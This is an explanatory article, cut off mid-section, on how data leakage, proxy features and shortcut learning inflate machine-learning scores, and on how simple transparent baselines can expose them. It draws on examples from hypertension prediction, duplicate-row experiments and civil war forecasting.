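# Transparent baselines as a tool for detecting leakage and shortcut learning

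## What are leakage, proxy features, shortcuts and transparent baselines?

A transparent baseline is a simple predictive model whose whole decision rule a person can read, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few measurements. Researchers compare it with a complex model, which is usually a black box, meaning that its rule has too many parts to read directly. Machine learning, which fits rules to examples instead of having people write them by hand, produces both kinds of model, and the complex kind often scores higher. The performance gap is the black box's score minus the baseline's score on the same test.

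If the black box scores much higher than the simple model, we can't tell why from the score alone. The black box may have found real structure in the data that the simple model cannot express, or it may have found something that gives the answer away in the test but will be missing or misleading once people use the model.

### Test sets, accuracy and AUC

Researchers normally divide their data at random into a training set and a test set. An algorithm fits a model to the training set, where it has the answers. The researchers then apply the model to the test set and compare its output with the answers they held back. They use separate test data because a flexible enough model can memorise its training examples without learning anything that applies to new data, a failure called overfitting.

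The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, but it is misleading when one outcome is rare. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, Afrifa-Yamoah, Peprah-Yamoah and colleagues (2026) followed 13,519 men who did not have high blood pressure at the start, and 9.7% developed it within ten years. A rule that predicts no high blood pressure for every man is right 90.3% of the time but identifies none of the future cases. The study's main model, at one of its cut-offs, identified 85.5% of them, although it was right for only 51.9% of the men.

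For this reason, many medical studies report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The "no" rule scores 0.5 because it ranks all cases equally. The chance level for accuracy, by contrast, depends on the test. For example, guessing gets 25% on a test with four equally likely answers.

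### The hypertension example

In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) tried to predict who in Maine would receive a first diagnosis of hypertension (high blood pressure) in the coming year. They used XGBoost, an algorithm that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Their model had 500 trees of up to five successive questions each, giving up to 16,000 end points, which makes it a black box. It reached an AUC of 0.917 on the records that the team used to build it and 0.870 on records from the following year. Earlier models, mostly regressions on a handful of risk factors, had scored between 0.71 and 0.81, but on other patients and with other tests, so the comparison is rough. Ye and colleagues nonetheless credited the improvement to their method and to predictors that earlier work had ignored.

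Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, examined the ranking of predictors in the appendix of a hypertension prediction study by Ye and colleagues. Five of the top six were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for lowering blood pressure. Ye and colleagues had excluded everyone with a recorded diagnosis of hypertension but kept people who were already taking drugs for it. The model could therefore score well by identifying patients who already had hypertension but no recorded diagnosis, which a doctor could do without an algorithm. Use of such a drug is a proxy feature, an input that stands in for the outcome, often because it is a consequence of the outcome.

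The letter asked for a corrected AUC, which would show how much the drugs inflated the score, but the journal noted that the study's corresponding author did not respond to its invitation to reply. Some of the drugs' weight may be legitimate, since doctors also prescribe several of them for heart failure and other conditions that go with high blood pressure. As a parallel case, the letter reports its own model for predicting which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. The AUC was 0.76 with mechanical ventilation among the predictors and 0.64 without it. Precision, the share of flagged patients who really were admitted, fell from 0.49 to 0.17 when ventilation was removed. Ventilation usually starts after admission, so it could not be used to predict admission.

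The Australian study guarded against this leak from the start. Afrifa-Yamoah and colleagues excluded men who reported a diagnosis and men to whom pharmacies had already dispensed blood-pressure drugs, 201 of whom appeared only in the pharmacy records. On the remaining men, a logistic regression scored 0.769 and XGBoost 0.771. These scores are lower than those in Maine, but the difference does not measure the Maine leak, because the population, time span and predictors also differ. The Australian study does, however, contain a controlled demonstration of leakage. Among 7,188 men with repeated surveys, the AUC rose from 0.754 to 0.811 when the team added features describing how each man had changed over the years. The entire gain came from one feature, a summary of the man's self-reported high blood pressure that drew partly on the years for which the models were meant to predict the disease.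 Without that feature, the AUC was 0.753.

### Three ways for the answer to leak

Leakage is information about the answer that reaches a model in testing but would not be available, or would not hold, when the model is used as claimed. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types under three headings. This scheme is useful because it covers faults in the data as well as errors in the code.

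They list four errors under unclean separation between training and test data: having no test set, preparing the two sets together, using both sets to choose features, and leaving duplicates in the data. Oversampling can cause this kind of leakage while looking harmless. Suppose a researcher has few sick patients and many healthy ones, generates extra sick cases from the existing ones to balance the data, and only then splits the data at random. Cases derived from the same patient end up in both sets, so the model is tested on information it saw in training.

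Kapoor and Narayanan treat illegitimate features as a separate category of leakage, with the hypertension drugs as their example. They don't divide it into sub-types, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem and takes knowledge of the field to judge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay, which staff finalise after the patient has left. A logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976 and XGBoost 0.973. The codes included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". A less obvious leak was the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which ranked 17th in importance for XGBoost, perhaps because clinicians are more likely to record a scratched eye when the patient is stable. Leaks this plain improve a simple model as much as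 a complex one, so no performance gap appears between them.

A feature can be fair to use for one claim but not for another. *Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy*, a study of antenatal care in Tanzania, used blood pressure as a predictor and also defined the outcome by blood-pressure thresholds. The authors acknowledged this as leakage and narrowed their claim from predicting future disease to screening for women whose blood pressure is already high.

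The remaining heading covers test sets that do not come from the population the claim is about. A study may test a forecast on data older than its training data, include the same people in both the training and test sets, or take its test cases from one region and claim success in another. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images, in which images of the same patient appeared in both sets. They place it here rather than under unclean separation because the claim concerned new patients, while the test measured performance on patients already in the training data. They also cite a study on detecting autism that dropped the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose, and so made its test easier than diagnosis in the clinic. Earlier writers had not counted this kind of biased sampling as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it has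 the same cause, a spurious link between features and outcome, and the same effect on the score.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use.

In a toy experiment on shortcut learning, researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to guessing when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. At least three rules solve the original test: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white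 pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test with the same arrangement can distinguish these rules, however many pictures it contains. To make the rules give different results, researchers have to move or resize the shapes so that position or size no longer predicts the answer.

The problem is older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to distinguish subtle shades of colour on the walls of a maze. This was surprising because rats have limited colour vision, but the rats were telling the shades apart by the smell of the paint.

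Leakage and shortcuts overlap heavily. For example, a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan classify this as biased sampling, and Geirhos and colleagues present it as a shortcut. Both are right, because leakage is a fault in the data or procedure, while a shortcut is something the model learns. In the Maine study, the drug record is the proxy feature, its inclusion among the predictors is the leakage, and predicting hypertension because a patient takes lisinopril is the shortcut.

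Leakage and shortcut learning can also occur separately. A researcher who picks features by their performance on the test set inflates the score even if the final model relies on no particular cue, and a leaking column does no harm in a model that ignores it. A network that recognises cows by the grass beneath them has taken a shortcut, even if the researchers split their photographs correctly. Whether the grass also counts as a leak depends on where the researchers claim the network works, because grass is a sound clue in photographs of pastures but fails for cows on a beach.

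### The family of transparent baselines

The simplest baseline is a fixed rule that isn't fitted to data, such as always giving the most common answer. The next simplest is a rule that uses one feature. In the Australian study, age alone gave an AUC of 0.680, which recovers much of the full model's performance.

Logistic regression combines several features in a weighted sum. If *p* is the probability of the outcome and *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the features, it fits the weights *b* in

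log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

and a reader can see from each weight how far, and in which direction, a feature pushes the prediction. An additive model replaces each term *bx* with a curve, so that risk can, say, stay flat until the age of 40 and then climb. It remains readable because each curve fits on a small graph. Short decision trees ask a few yes-or-no questions in sequence, and rule lists run through "if … then" statements until one applies. For text, the usual choice is a word count, which gives each word a weight and ignores word order entirely.

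Transparency comes in degrees. A logistic regression on thousands of diagnosis codes has a simple form but too many coefficients for anyone to read in full. Smaller models often perform almost as well. Afrifa-Yamoah and colleagues found that a logistic regression on six variables scored 0.767, compared with 0.769 with all 25.

### Where the idea comes from

The observation that simple rules do surprisingly well goes back at least to Holte's *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993). Holte wrote a program that finds the best rule on a single feature and compared it with C4, then a leading decision-tree algorithm, on 16 datasets, averaging each comparison over 25 random splits. The one-feature rules were 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average, and only 3.1 points less accurate on 14 of the datasets. On a dataset of chess endgames, however,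 their accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 99.2% for C4. Nearly all the features in that dataset have just two values, and no single feature predicts the winner well. In *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006), Holte reported that a two-level decision tree reached 86.9% on the same data. Holte recommended starting with the simplest rule and moving to complex ones only when it proves inadequate, because nobody can tell in advance how much a simple rule will capture.

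Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, turned this into a broader criticism. For ten randomly chosen datasets Hand computed the share of the achievable improvement that a linear rule delivers:

(*m*₀ − *m*_L) / (*m*₀ − *m*_T)

where *m*₀ is the error rate of always choosing the most common class, *m*_L that of the linear rule, and *m*_T that of the best method in the literature. The lowest share was about 85%. Hand argued that the small remainder could easily vanish in practice, since the cases a model meets in use rarely come from quite the same distribution as the data behind it. The measure flatters the simple rule somewhat. On one image dataset the linear rule achieved 91% of the possible gain and still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method, 8.3% against 1.4%. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that overhyped methods can still be important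 progress, and Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agreed that the advances were substantial while maintaining that they were smaller than people imagined.

Research on leakage developed separately, partly out of public prediction contests in which the data revealed the answers. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, defined leakage as information about the target that should not be legitimately available, and proposed strictly separating what a model may learn from and what it must predict. They also presented ways to detect leaks in data that someone else had collected. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues held that no statistical method can identify leakage. The two positions are probably closer than they sound, because statistics can flag a feature that predicts suspiciously well, but someone still has to find out when and why that value entered the record. Kapoor and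 Narayanan's survey found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They brought the two lines of work together by correcting the leaks in studies of civil war and finding that the complex models' supposed advantage over logistic regression disappeared.

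## Why would leakage or a shortcut show up in a comparison with a simple model?

Researchers use simple models to look for leakage in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, the gap alarm, they give the black box and the baseline the same inputs and check whether the black box outperforms the baseline by a suspicious margin. In the second, the baseline alarm, they run a baseline that should fail, because its rule is too crude or its inputs are too poor for the task, and check whether it succeeds.

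The two alarms support different conclusions. A large gap alone can come from either a leak or real structure. In Holte's chess endgames, decision trees far outscored one-feature rules because the winner depends on combinations of features. The baseline alarm is more direct. If a baseline succeeds where it should fail, a model can pass the test without the skill the test is meant to measure. With the pictures of stars and moons, for example, a rule could add up the brightness of the pixels, with positive weights in the two corners where the stars appear and negative weights in the other two. It would ignore shape and still get every picture in the original test right.

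Even a blatant leak may not produce a gap between the simple model's score and the complex model's. In the study of hospital deaths by Ramadan and colleagues, logistic regression did as well as XGBoost and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) when all of them used leaked diagnosis codes. The high scores were the warning sign, because these models used only the codes and still beat published models that also used many other parts of the same hospital's records.

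### What a leak does to the gap

A little arithmetic explains the silence. If a leak raises both scores, then

leaky gap = clean gap + (black box's gain − baseline's gain)

If a leak adds 0.2 to the scores of both the black box and the baseline, the gap between them does not change. If it adds 0.03 to the black box and 0.01 to the baseline, the gap widens by 0.02, which is easy to overlook. If the baseline gains more, the gap shrinks. A wide gap can therefore reveal a leak only when the leak favours the more complex model.

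A plain proxy feature helps a simple model as much as a complex one. Suppose that 90% of the patients with a condition take a certain drug, and 10% of the other patients do. Logistic regression needs only one large weight on the drug column to rank every patient who takes it above every patient who doesn't, which gives an AUC of 0.90. A forest of 500 trees can do no better with that column, because it has only two values and so allows only one split. The forest may still get more out of the other features, but the higher the proxy raises both scores, the less room there is for a difference between them.

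### Why duplicates reward memorisation

Duplicates work differently, because they can raise a model's score even when the features predict nothing. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a fifth of the test rows also appear in the training set with their labels. An unrestricted decision tree keeps splitting the training rows until each end point holds rows with only one label. A copied test row has the same feature values as its copy in the training set, so it reaches the same end point and gets the right label. The tree is right on all of the copied fifth and on about half of the rest, or about 60% overall.

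A logistic regression on 18 features has only 19 numbers to adjust. One row among 1,500 changes each of them very slightly, and any such change also affects the predictions for all the other rows. The model therefore can't memorize the answer for a single row, and its accuracy stays near 50%, leaving a ten-point gap between the two models even though the data contain no signal.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this effect and many others on 2,047 public datasets. Each dataset is a table with a yes-or-no outcome, and the median one has about 1,900 rows and 18 features. Roth used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the rows into five parts and tests a model on each part after training on the other four. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct procedure and a leaky one that differed only in a single deliberate fault, using the same folds and random seed, and recorded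 the change in AUC. This pairing removes the differences between datasets that make published scores hard to compare.

For the duplicates, Roth copied test rows into the training data at three rates and tried six algorithms. The table gives the effect size *d*_z, the average change in AUC across datasets divided by the standard deviation of that change.

| Algorithm | 5% copies | 10% copies | 30% copies |
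|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

The order follows how well each algorithm can memorise single rows. Naive Bayes stores little more than the average and spread of each feature within each class. A nearest-neighbour model keeps the whole training set and looks up the most similar cases, so it matches a copied test row to its duplicate in the training set. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the rows, so some of its trees are trained without a given copy.

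A model's capacity to memorise is different from its skill at prediction. XGBoost is powerful, but it gains less from copies than a single unrestricted decision tree does, because its default settings limit each tree to six successive splits and penalise extreme outputs. Although people often count decision trees as transparent, only a short one can serve as the low-capacity baseline, because an unrestricted tree memorises more than any of the black boxes in the table.

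The effect size also makes the leak seem easier to notice than it would be in practice. In AUC, the decision tree gained only 0.011 more than logistic regression at 5% copies and 0.064 more at 30%. A difference of 0.011 would pass for an ordinary difference between two methods. Roth tested naive Bayes and XGBoost on only 989 of the datasets, so the order of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact sizes of the gaps between them. Roth did not test neural networks, but expects them to gain at least as much as random forests if nothing restrains them.

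A linear model can memorise too if it has enough inputs. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) used brain scans from four studies of children and young people to predict age, attention problems and the score on a reasoning test. The features were the correlations in activity between every pair of 268 brain regions. This gave 35,778 features, of which the study kept 5%. It measured success by the correlation *r* between predicted and true values.

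When they repeated 20% of the subjects in the data, *r* rose by between 0.06 and 0.45 for support vector regression, the most affected of their three methods. It rose by between 0.04 and 0.29 for ridge regression, which is a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights. For the least affected method, which adds the selected connections together before fitting a line, it rose by between 0 and 0.17. Ridge regression has the form of a transparent baseline, but here it had about 1,800 weights, and the smallest study had at most 605 participants. With more weights than people, a weighted sum can fit each person separately. Having few inputs relative to the number of cases limits memorisation, so a linear form alone does not guarantee a low-capacity baseline.

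Leakage inflated performance most where the model predicted worst without it. In the smallest study, ridge regression predicted age well without any leak (*r* = 0.80), and the repeated subjects added only 0.04. It could not predict attention problems without a leak (*r* = 0.01), but the repeated subjects added 0.28. These repeats were exact copies, whereas a second scan of the same person would differ somewhat from the first. Near-copies may leak much less. When Rosenblatt and colleagues allowed twins to be split between the training and test sets, *r* rose by only 0.02 to 0.04.

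### Leaks from preparing the data and choosing the model

Scaling all the data before splitting it changed the average AUC by 0.000 in Roth's data, for both logistic regression and random forests. Scaling means subtracting each column's average and dividing by its spread, and textbooks rightly warn researchers to split the data before doing this or anything else. Roth tabulates nine faults of this kind, and none raised the AUC by more than 0.001. Scaling had so little effect because it doesn't use the labels, and because adding a few hundred rows barely changes a column's average.

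*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reached the same conclusion with a smaller experiment of similar design. It compared 600 pairs of clean and leaky runs, covering five leakage mechanisms, eight datasets, three algorithms and five random splits. On average, scaling on all the data lowered the AUC by 0.0001 and filling in missing values with medians from all the data lowered it by 0.0011, but neither change differs reliably from zero.

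The other three mechanisms did inflate the scores, but they treated the algorithms very differently:

| Leak | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Effect on the gap between forest and regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of 20% of the test rows | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.55 | widens by 1.90 |
| Choosing features with the test labels | +2.51 | +2.53 | +0.74 | shrinks by 1.77 |
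| Target encoding with the test labels | +2.56 | +2.60 | +2.09 | shrinks by 0.47 |

The copies again helped logistic regression least. Sharma's forest gained more than the nearest-neighbour model, the reverse of Roth's order. The two results need not conflict, because Roth ranked the algorithms by *d*_z, and a smaller but steadier gain can have a higher *d*_z.

For the feature-selection leak, Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset and kept the 25 columns most strongly associated with the outcome. In the leaky runs, the selection also used the test labels. With so many noise columns, a few match the labels by chance in both the training and the test rows, and the leaky selection picks them. A forest already gives little weight to weak columns, so it gained less from the leak than logistic regression did. This leak would have reassured a researcher who relied on the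 gap alarm, because it narrowed the gap between the simple model and the complex one.

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the rows in that category. If the average includes a test row's own label, part of the answer ends up in an ordinary numeric column, where any algorithm can use it. Sharma showed this with a random category unrelated to the outcome. The AUC of logistic regression rose by 5.87 points with about two rows per category and by 0.61 points with fifty, because each label then made up a much smaller share of its average.

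Sharma's study used only eight datasets, and on four of them the clean AUC was already above 0.98, which left little room for inflation. But Roth's much larger collection gives similar averages. Target encoding added 0.021 there, compared with 0.0242 in Sharma's study. Choosing features on all the data added 0.018 in Roth's datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, compared with 0.0193 in Sharma's study. It added almost nothing in Roth's datasets with fewer features per row.

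Choosing the model on the test set had one of the largest effects that Roth measured. From a pool of 19 configurations of forests, logistic regressions and decision trees, picking the best of ten by test score gave an AUC 0.040 higher on average than picking one at random. The score rose on 92% of the datasets. The effect on the gap between the black box and the baseline depends on which gets more attempts. If a team tries ten versions of its black box and only one baseline, most of the increase goes to the black box.

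Some of that 0.040 is a real improvement, since the best of ten models is often better than a randomly chosen one. To estimate how much is luck, Roth ran one algorithm with ten random seeds, kept the best result, and assumed that the gain was pure luck. By this estimate, luck makes up about 90% of the increase at 1,900 rows and about 8% at 100,000 rows. The estimate is shaky because luck should shrink with the square root of the number of rows, which would reduce the gain from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000. Roth measured 0.007 at 5,000 rows, though on a different mix of datasets.

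Picking the best of several seeds can also create a small gap on its own. Logistic regression reaches the same weights whatever the seed, so trying more seeds gained it nothing. Random forests gained 0.016 from the best of ten seeds and 0.026 from the best of a hundred. In another of Roth's experiments, the gain from ten seeds was 0.045, so the size of the forest's advantage is uncertain, but it clearly has one.

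Finally, the test set may be faulty for both models. If the data have an order in time, a random split lets models train on later cases and predict earlier ones. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, Roth found that models scored 0.023 higher on average with random splits than when tested on later data. Only 57% of these datasets showed any increase, and a few, such as credit-card fraud, where patterns change quickly, account for much of the average. Because both models are tested on the same faulty split, there is no particular reason to expect a gap between them.

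### Leaks that a linear model cannot use

The widest false gaps come from leaks in a form that the baseline cannot use. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) traced one such gap to a standard method for removing bias. Suppose a team wants to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings. Many people with ADHD also have depression, so the team could build a depression detector by accident. The usual remedy is to fit a linear regression that predicts each feature from the depression score, and to keep only the part of the feature that the regression doesn't explain.

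If the team records depression as yes or no, this amounts to subtracting each group's average. For example, a feature that is always 0 or 1 might average 0.40 in one group and 0.42 in the other. After the subtraction, people in the group with the lower average have the values −0.40 and 0.60, and everyone else has −0.42 and 0.58. Both groups now average zero, which removes the feature's linear relationship with depression, so a logistic regression predicting group from this feature gives it no weight. But each of the four values occurs in only one group, so a tree with three cut-offs can use the remaining nonlinear relationship to identify everyone's group without error.

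As an extreme test, Hamdan and colleagues tried to remove the outcome itself from the features. On data about bank customers, this raised the AUC of a tree with at most two successive questions from 0.75 to 0.98, even though the altered features were almost identical to the originals. They then repeated the test after shuffling each feature, which destroys any real link with the outcome. The tree scored 0.48 without the removal step and 0.99 with it, so the step itself must have leaked the outcome into the features. Across ten datasets, forests improved on seven and trees on eight, while logistic regression got worse.

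The same thing happens with realistic data. In their preprint, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) used speech recordings from 126 people, half of them with ADHD, and 6,016 features. A random forest scored 0.71. After the team tried to remove the effects of age, sex, education and depression, it scored 0.86. Doing this for depression alone gave 0.91, and the score was still 0.84 with shuffled features. Most of the forest's apparent skill could therefore have come from the depression scores the method was supposed to remove.

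In this case, whether a performance gap between the black box and the baseline reveals the leak depends on the type of baseline. On the bank data, a transparent tree with two successive questions would have scored almost perfectly, as would any black box, leaving little gap between them. Logistic regression would have scored far lower. Researchers who run both kinds of baseline are more likely to notice such a leak.

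### A formal measure of what a model can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that makes this idea exact. Its motivating example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory, the encrypted text holds as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Someone with limited computing power can't use that information.

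Their measure therefore depends on a family *V* of permitted models, for instance all logistic regressions. Each model *f* in the family assigns a probability to every possible outcome *Y*, either from the input *X* or from an empty input ∅. The uncertainty that remains for the best model in the family is

*H*_V(*Y*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[∅](*Y*)

*H*_V(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*)

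and the usable information is the difference:

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*)

The measure is in bits and equals Shannon's mutual information if *V* contains every possible function. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that it counts only linearly usable information if *V* contains only linear models.

Take an outcome that is "yes" in half of all cases. Without any input, the best a model can do is to assign 0.5 to each answer, which leaves an uncertainty of 1 bit. Now add a proxy column that matches the outcome 90% of the time. The best model assigns 0.9 to the answer that the column indicates, and the remaining uncertainty is

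−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The column therefore holds about 0.53 bits of usable information for both logistic regressions and short trees, so it produces no gap between them, which is the silent case. If the two groups in the ADHD example are the two outcomes, the column with four values holds 0 bits for logistic regressions and 1 bit for trees with two successive splits, which is the largest possible gap.

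Xu and colleagues also prove that enlarging a family never makes its best prediction worse. Some gap in favour of the more flexible family is therefore normal, and only a large one can be suspicious.

This measure doesn't capture the effect of duplicates, because it describes the whole population of cases, and copying a few rows doesn't change what the features reveal about that population. The copies distort the estimate that researchers make from their sample. Xu and colleagues give a limit on the error of such estimates, which is looser for more complex model families. Their proof assumes independent cases, so it doesn't cover copies, but the result is consistent with Roth's ordering of the six algorithms.

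The measure can also express the baseline alarm, if researchers keep the family fixed and cut down the input. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, did this with BERT, an early language model, on a well-known test of language understanding. Each item has two sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They calculated the usable information for each item separately:

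PVI(*x* → *y*) = −log₂ *g*[∅](*y*) + log₂ *g*′[*x*](*y*)

where *g* is the model they trained without the input and *g*′ the one they trained with it. With both sentences, the average for the three answers ranged from 1.06 to 1.31 bits. The first sentence alone gave almost nothing. The second sentence alone gave 0.55 to 0.59 bits, although nobody can say whether a sentence follows from another without reading the other. Something in the wording of the second sentences must give the answers away.

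The measure cannot show whether the information is legitimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues studied posts that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They found 0.724 bits of usable information in the full text and 0.490 bits in just 50 potentially offensive words. A slur is fair evidence of hate speech, but a model that depends on slurs will miss hateful posts that contain none, so the 50 words are a shortcut if the system has to catch those posts too.

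The table below matches each kind of leak with the two alarms. The entries for time order and shortcuts are inferences from how those problems work, because none of these experiments compared simple and complex models on them. The table also omits base rates, since Roth and Sharma introduced their leaks deliberately and their results show how large each effect can be but not how often such leaks occur.

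| Leak or shortcut | Gap alarm | Baseline alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of test rows in the training data | Yes, if the black box can memorise and the baseline cannot; weak when copies are few | No, unless the baseline has more inputs than cases |
| Plain proxy feature | No; both scores rise | Yes, if a model with only that feature scores too well |
| Features chosen with the test labels | No; the gap may shrink | Yes, if a model with only noise columns beats chance |
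| Target encoding with the test labels | No; both scores rise | Yes, if a random category seems to predict the outcome |
| Linear removal of a confound | Yes against logistic regression, no against a short tree | Yes, if a tree succeeds on shuffled features |
| Scaling or filling gaps on all the data | No; almost no inflation in tabular data | No |
| Model or seed chosen on the test set | Yes, if only the black box gets the extra attempts | No |
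| Random split of data with a time order | Unreliable; both models take the same faulty test | No |
| Shortcut in one part of the input | Only if the baseline cannot use it | Yes, if a model with only that part beats chance |

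## How often does a large gap turn out to be leakage?

Nobody knows how often a large gap turns out to be leakage, because no study has checked a random sample of them. That would require obtaining the data and code for papers in which a black box far outscores a simple model, repairing any faults and scoring both models again. The closest work covers one small field, the prediction of civil wars. Medicine has much more evidence, but it is less direct. It shows how leaky and clean studies differ on average, or how many papers contain a leak, but not what caused particular gaps.

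### Civil war prediction

Political scientists long used logistic regression to explain why civil wars start. From 2016 onwards, several papers reported that random forests and similar models predicted these wars far better. For their preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers on the subject published between January 2016 and May 2021 and found 124. Only 15 of these focused on predicting civil war and used separate training and test data, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data. They checked the text and code of all 12 and reran the analysis wherever they found an error. They found leakage in four papers, the same four that claimed a complex model had beaten logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations.

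The earliest of them, by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), mishandled missing values. More than 95% of the values in its test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables were blank in every row. The team filled the gaps in the training and test data together with a method that also used the outcome, so the new values contained information about the answer. One important variable was agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy. Its values for war and peace overlapped heavily in the original data but separated completely in the filled-in data, where the peace values were bunched in a narrow range. A random forest can learn to predict peace whenever a value falls within that range, but logistic regression can't, because its prediction can only rise or only fall as a variable increases.

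By contrast, Sharma's column medians ignore the outcome, so filling in missing values with them did almost no harm. Kapoor and Narayanan also ran a simulation with a single predictor, in which they deleted some of its values and filled them in using Muchlinski and colleagues' procedure. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the forest appeared.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the filled-in training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had released and split it into their own training and test sets, so the outcome had already shaped the values in both sets. Wang's paper was a critique of the 2016 study, but neither it nor a second published critique identified the problem. The error remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues issued in reply.

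Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019; not the team that defined leakage in 2012) made a different mistake by including several predictors that record the outcome, such as the number of civil wars in progress according to other datasets, and the length of the war, which is blank unless a war began.

The table shows the scores of the best complex model and the best logistic regression in each paper, before and after Kapoor and Narayanan's corrections. The scores are AUCs except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

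| Paper | Complex model, published | Regression, published | Complex model, corrected | Regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Aaron Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

Wang's gap fell from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later ones, the gap became slightly negative, with a score of 0.77 against 0.80 for the baseline. In the 2016 paper, the published gap over the best regression was only 0.04, but rerunning the code gave a gap of 0.12 (0.95 against 0.83). The leak had also raised the regressions' scores in that paper. The one that scored 0.68 after correction had scored 0.82 before.

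The gap in the last row was never large, although the paper attached significance to it. The proxy features raised accuracy by 0.016 for the complex model and 0.015 for the regression, so the gap barely changed, as expected with a plain proxy. The paper's only fixed rule was to predict peace every time, which is right in 86.1% of cases. Kapoor and Narayanan tried another fixed rule, predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome. It was right in 97.5% of cases, and none of the corrected models beat it.

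### How much four out of four supports

Suppose that a share *p* of all claimed victories over logistic regression are due to leakage. The chance that four independent claims all turn out leaky is *p*⁴. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from the value of *p* at which this chance is 2.5% up to 100%:

*p*⁴ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.40

Four out of four is therefore compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 100%. The four papers are also not independent, because three of them inherited their fault from the same filled-in dataset. If those three count as one case, the result is two out of two, and the lower limit drops to 16%. They are also the only papers with large gaps, so every large gap in this study comes from one mishandled dataset.

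The other eight papers strengthen the evidence somewhat. If leakage were unrelated to claims of victory, four errors distributed at random among the 12 papers would have a 1 in 495 chance of falling on exactly the four that claimed victory. The shared dataset weakens this argument too, but luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the match.

One of the eight shows that a gap can also arise by chance. Blair and Sambanis (2020) reported that a model built on theoretically chosen features outperformed several alternatives, with an AUC of 0.85. Their test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for the AUC. None of the differences between the models was statistically significant. Nine of the 12 papers included no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons.

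### Clinical prediction models

Medicine offers many more comparisons. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning from 71 clinical studies. They judged 145 comparisons to be at low risk of bias and 137 at high risk. For each group they averaged the difference in logit(AUC), where

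logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC))

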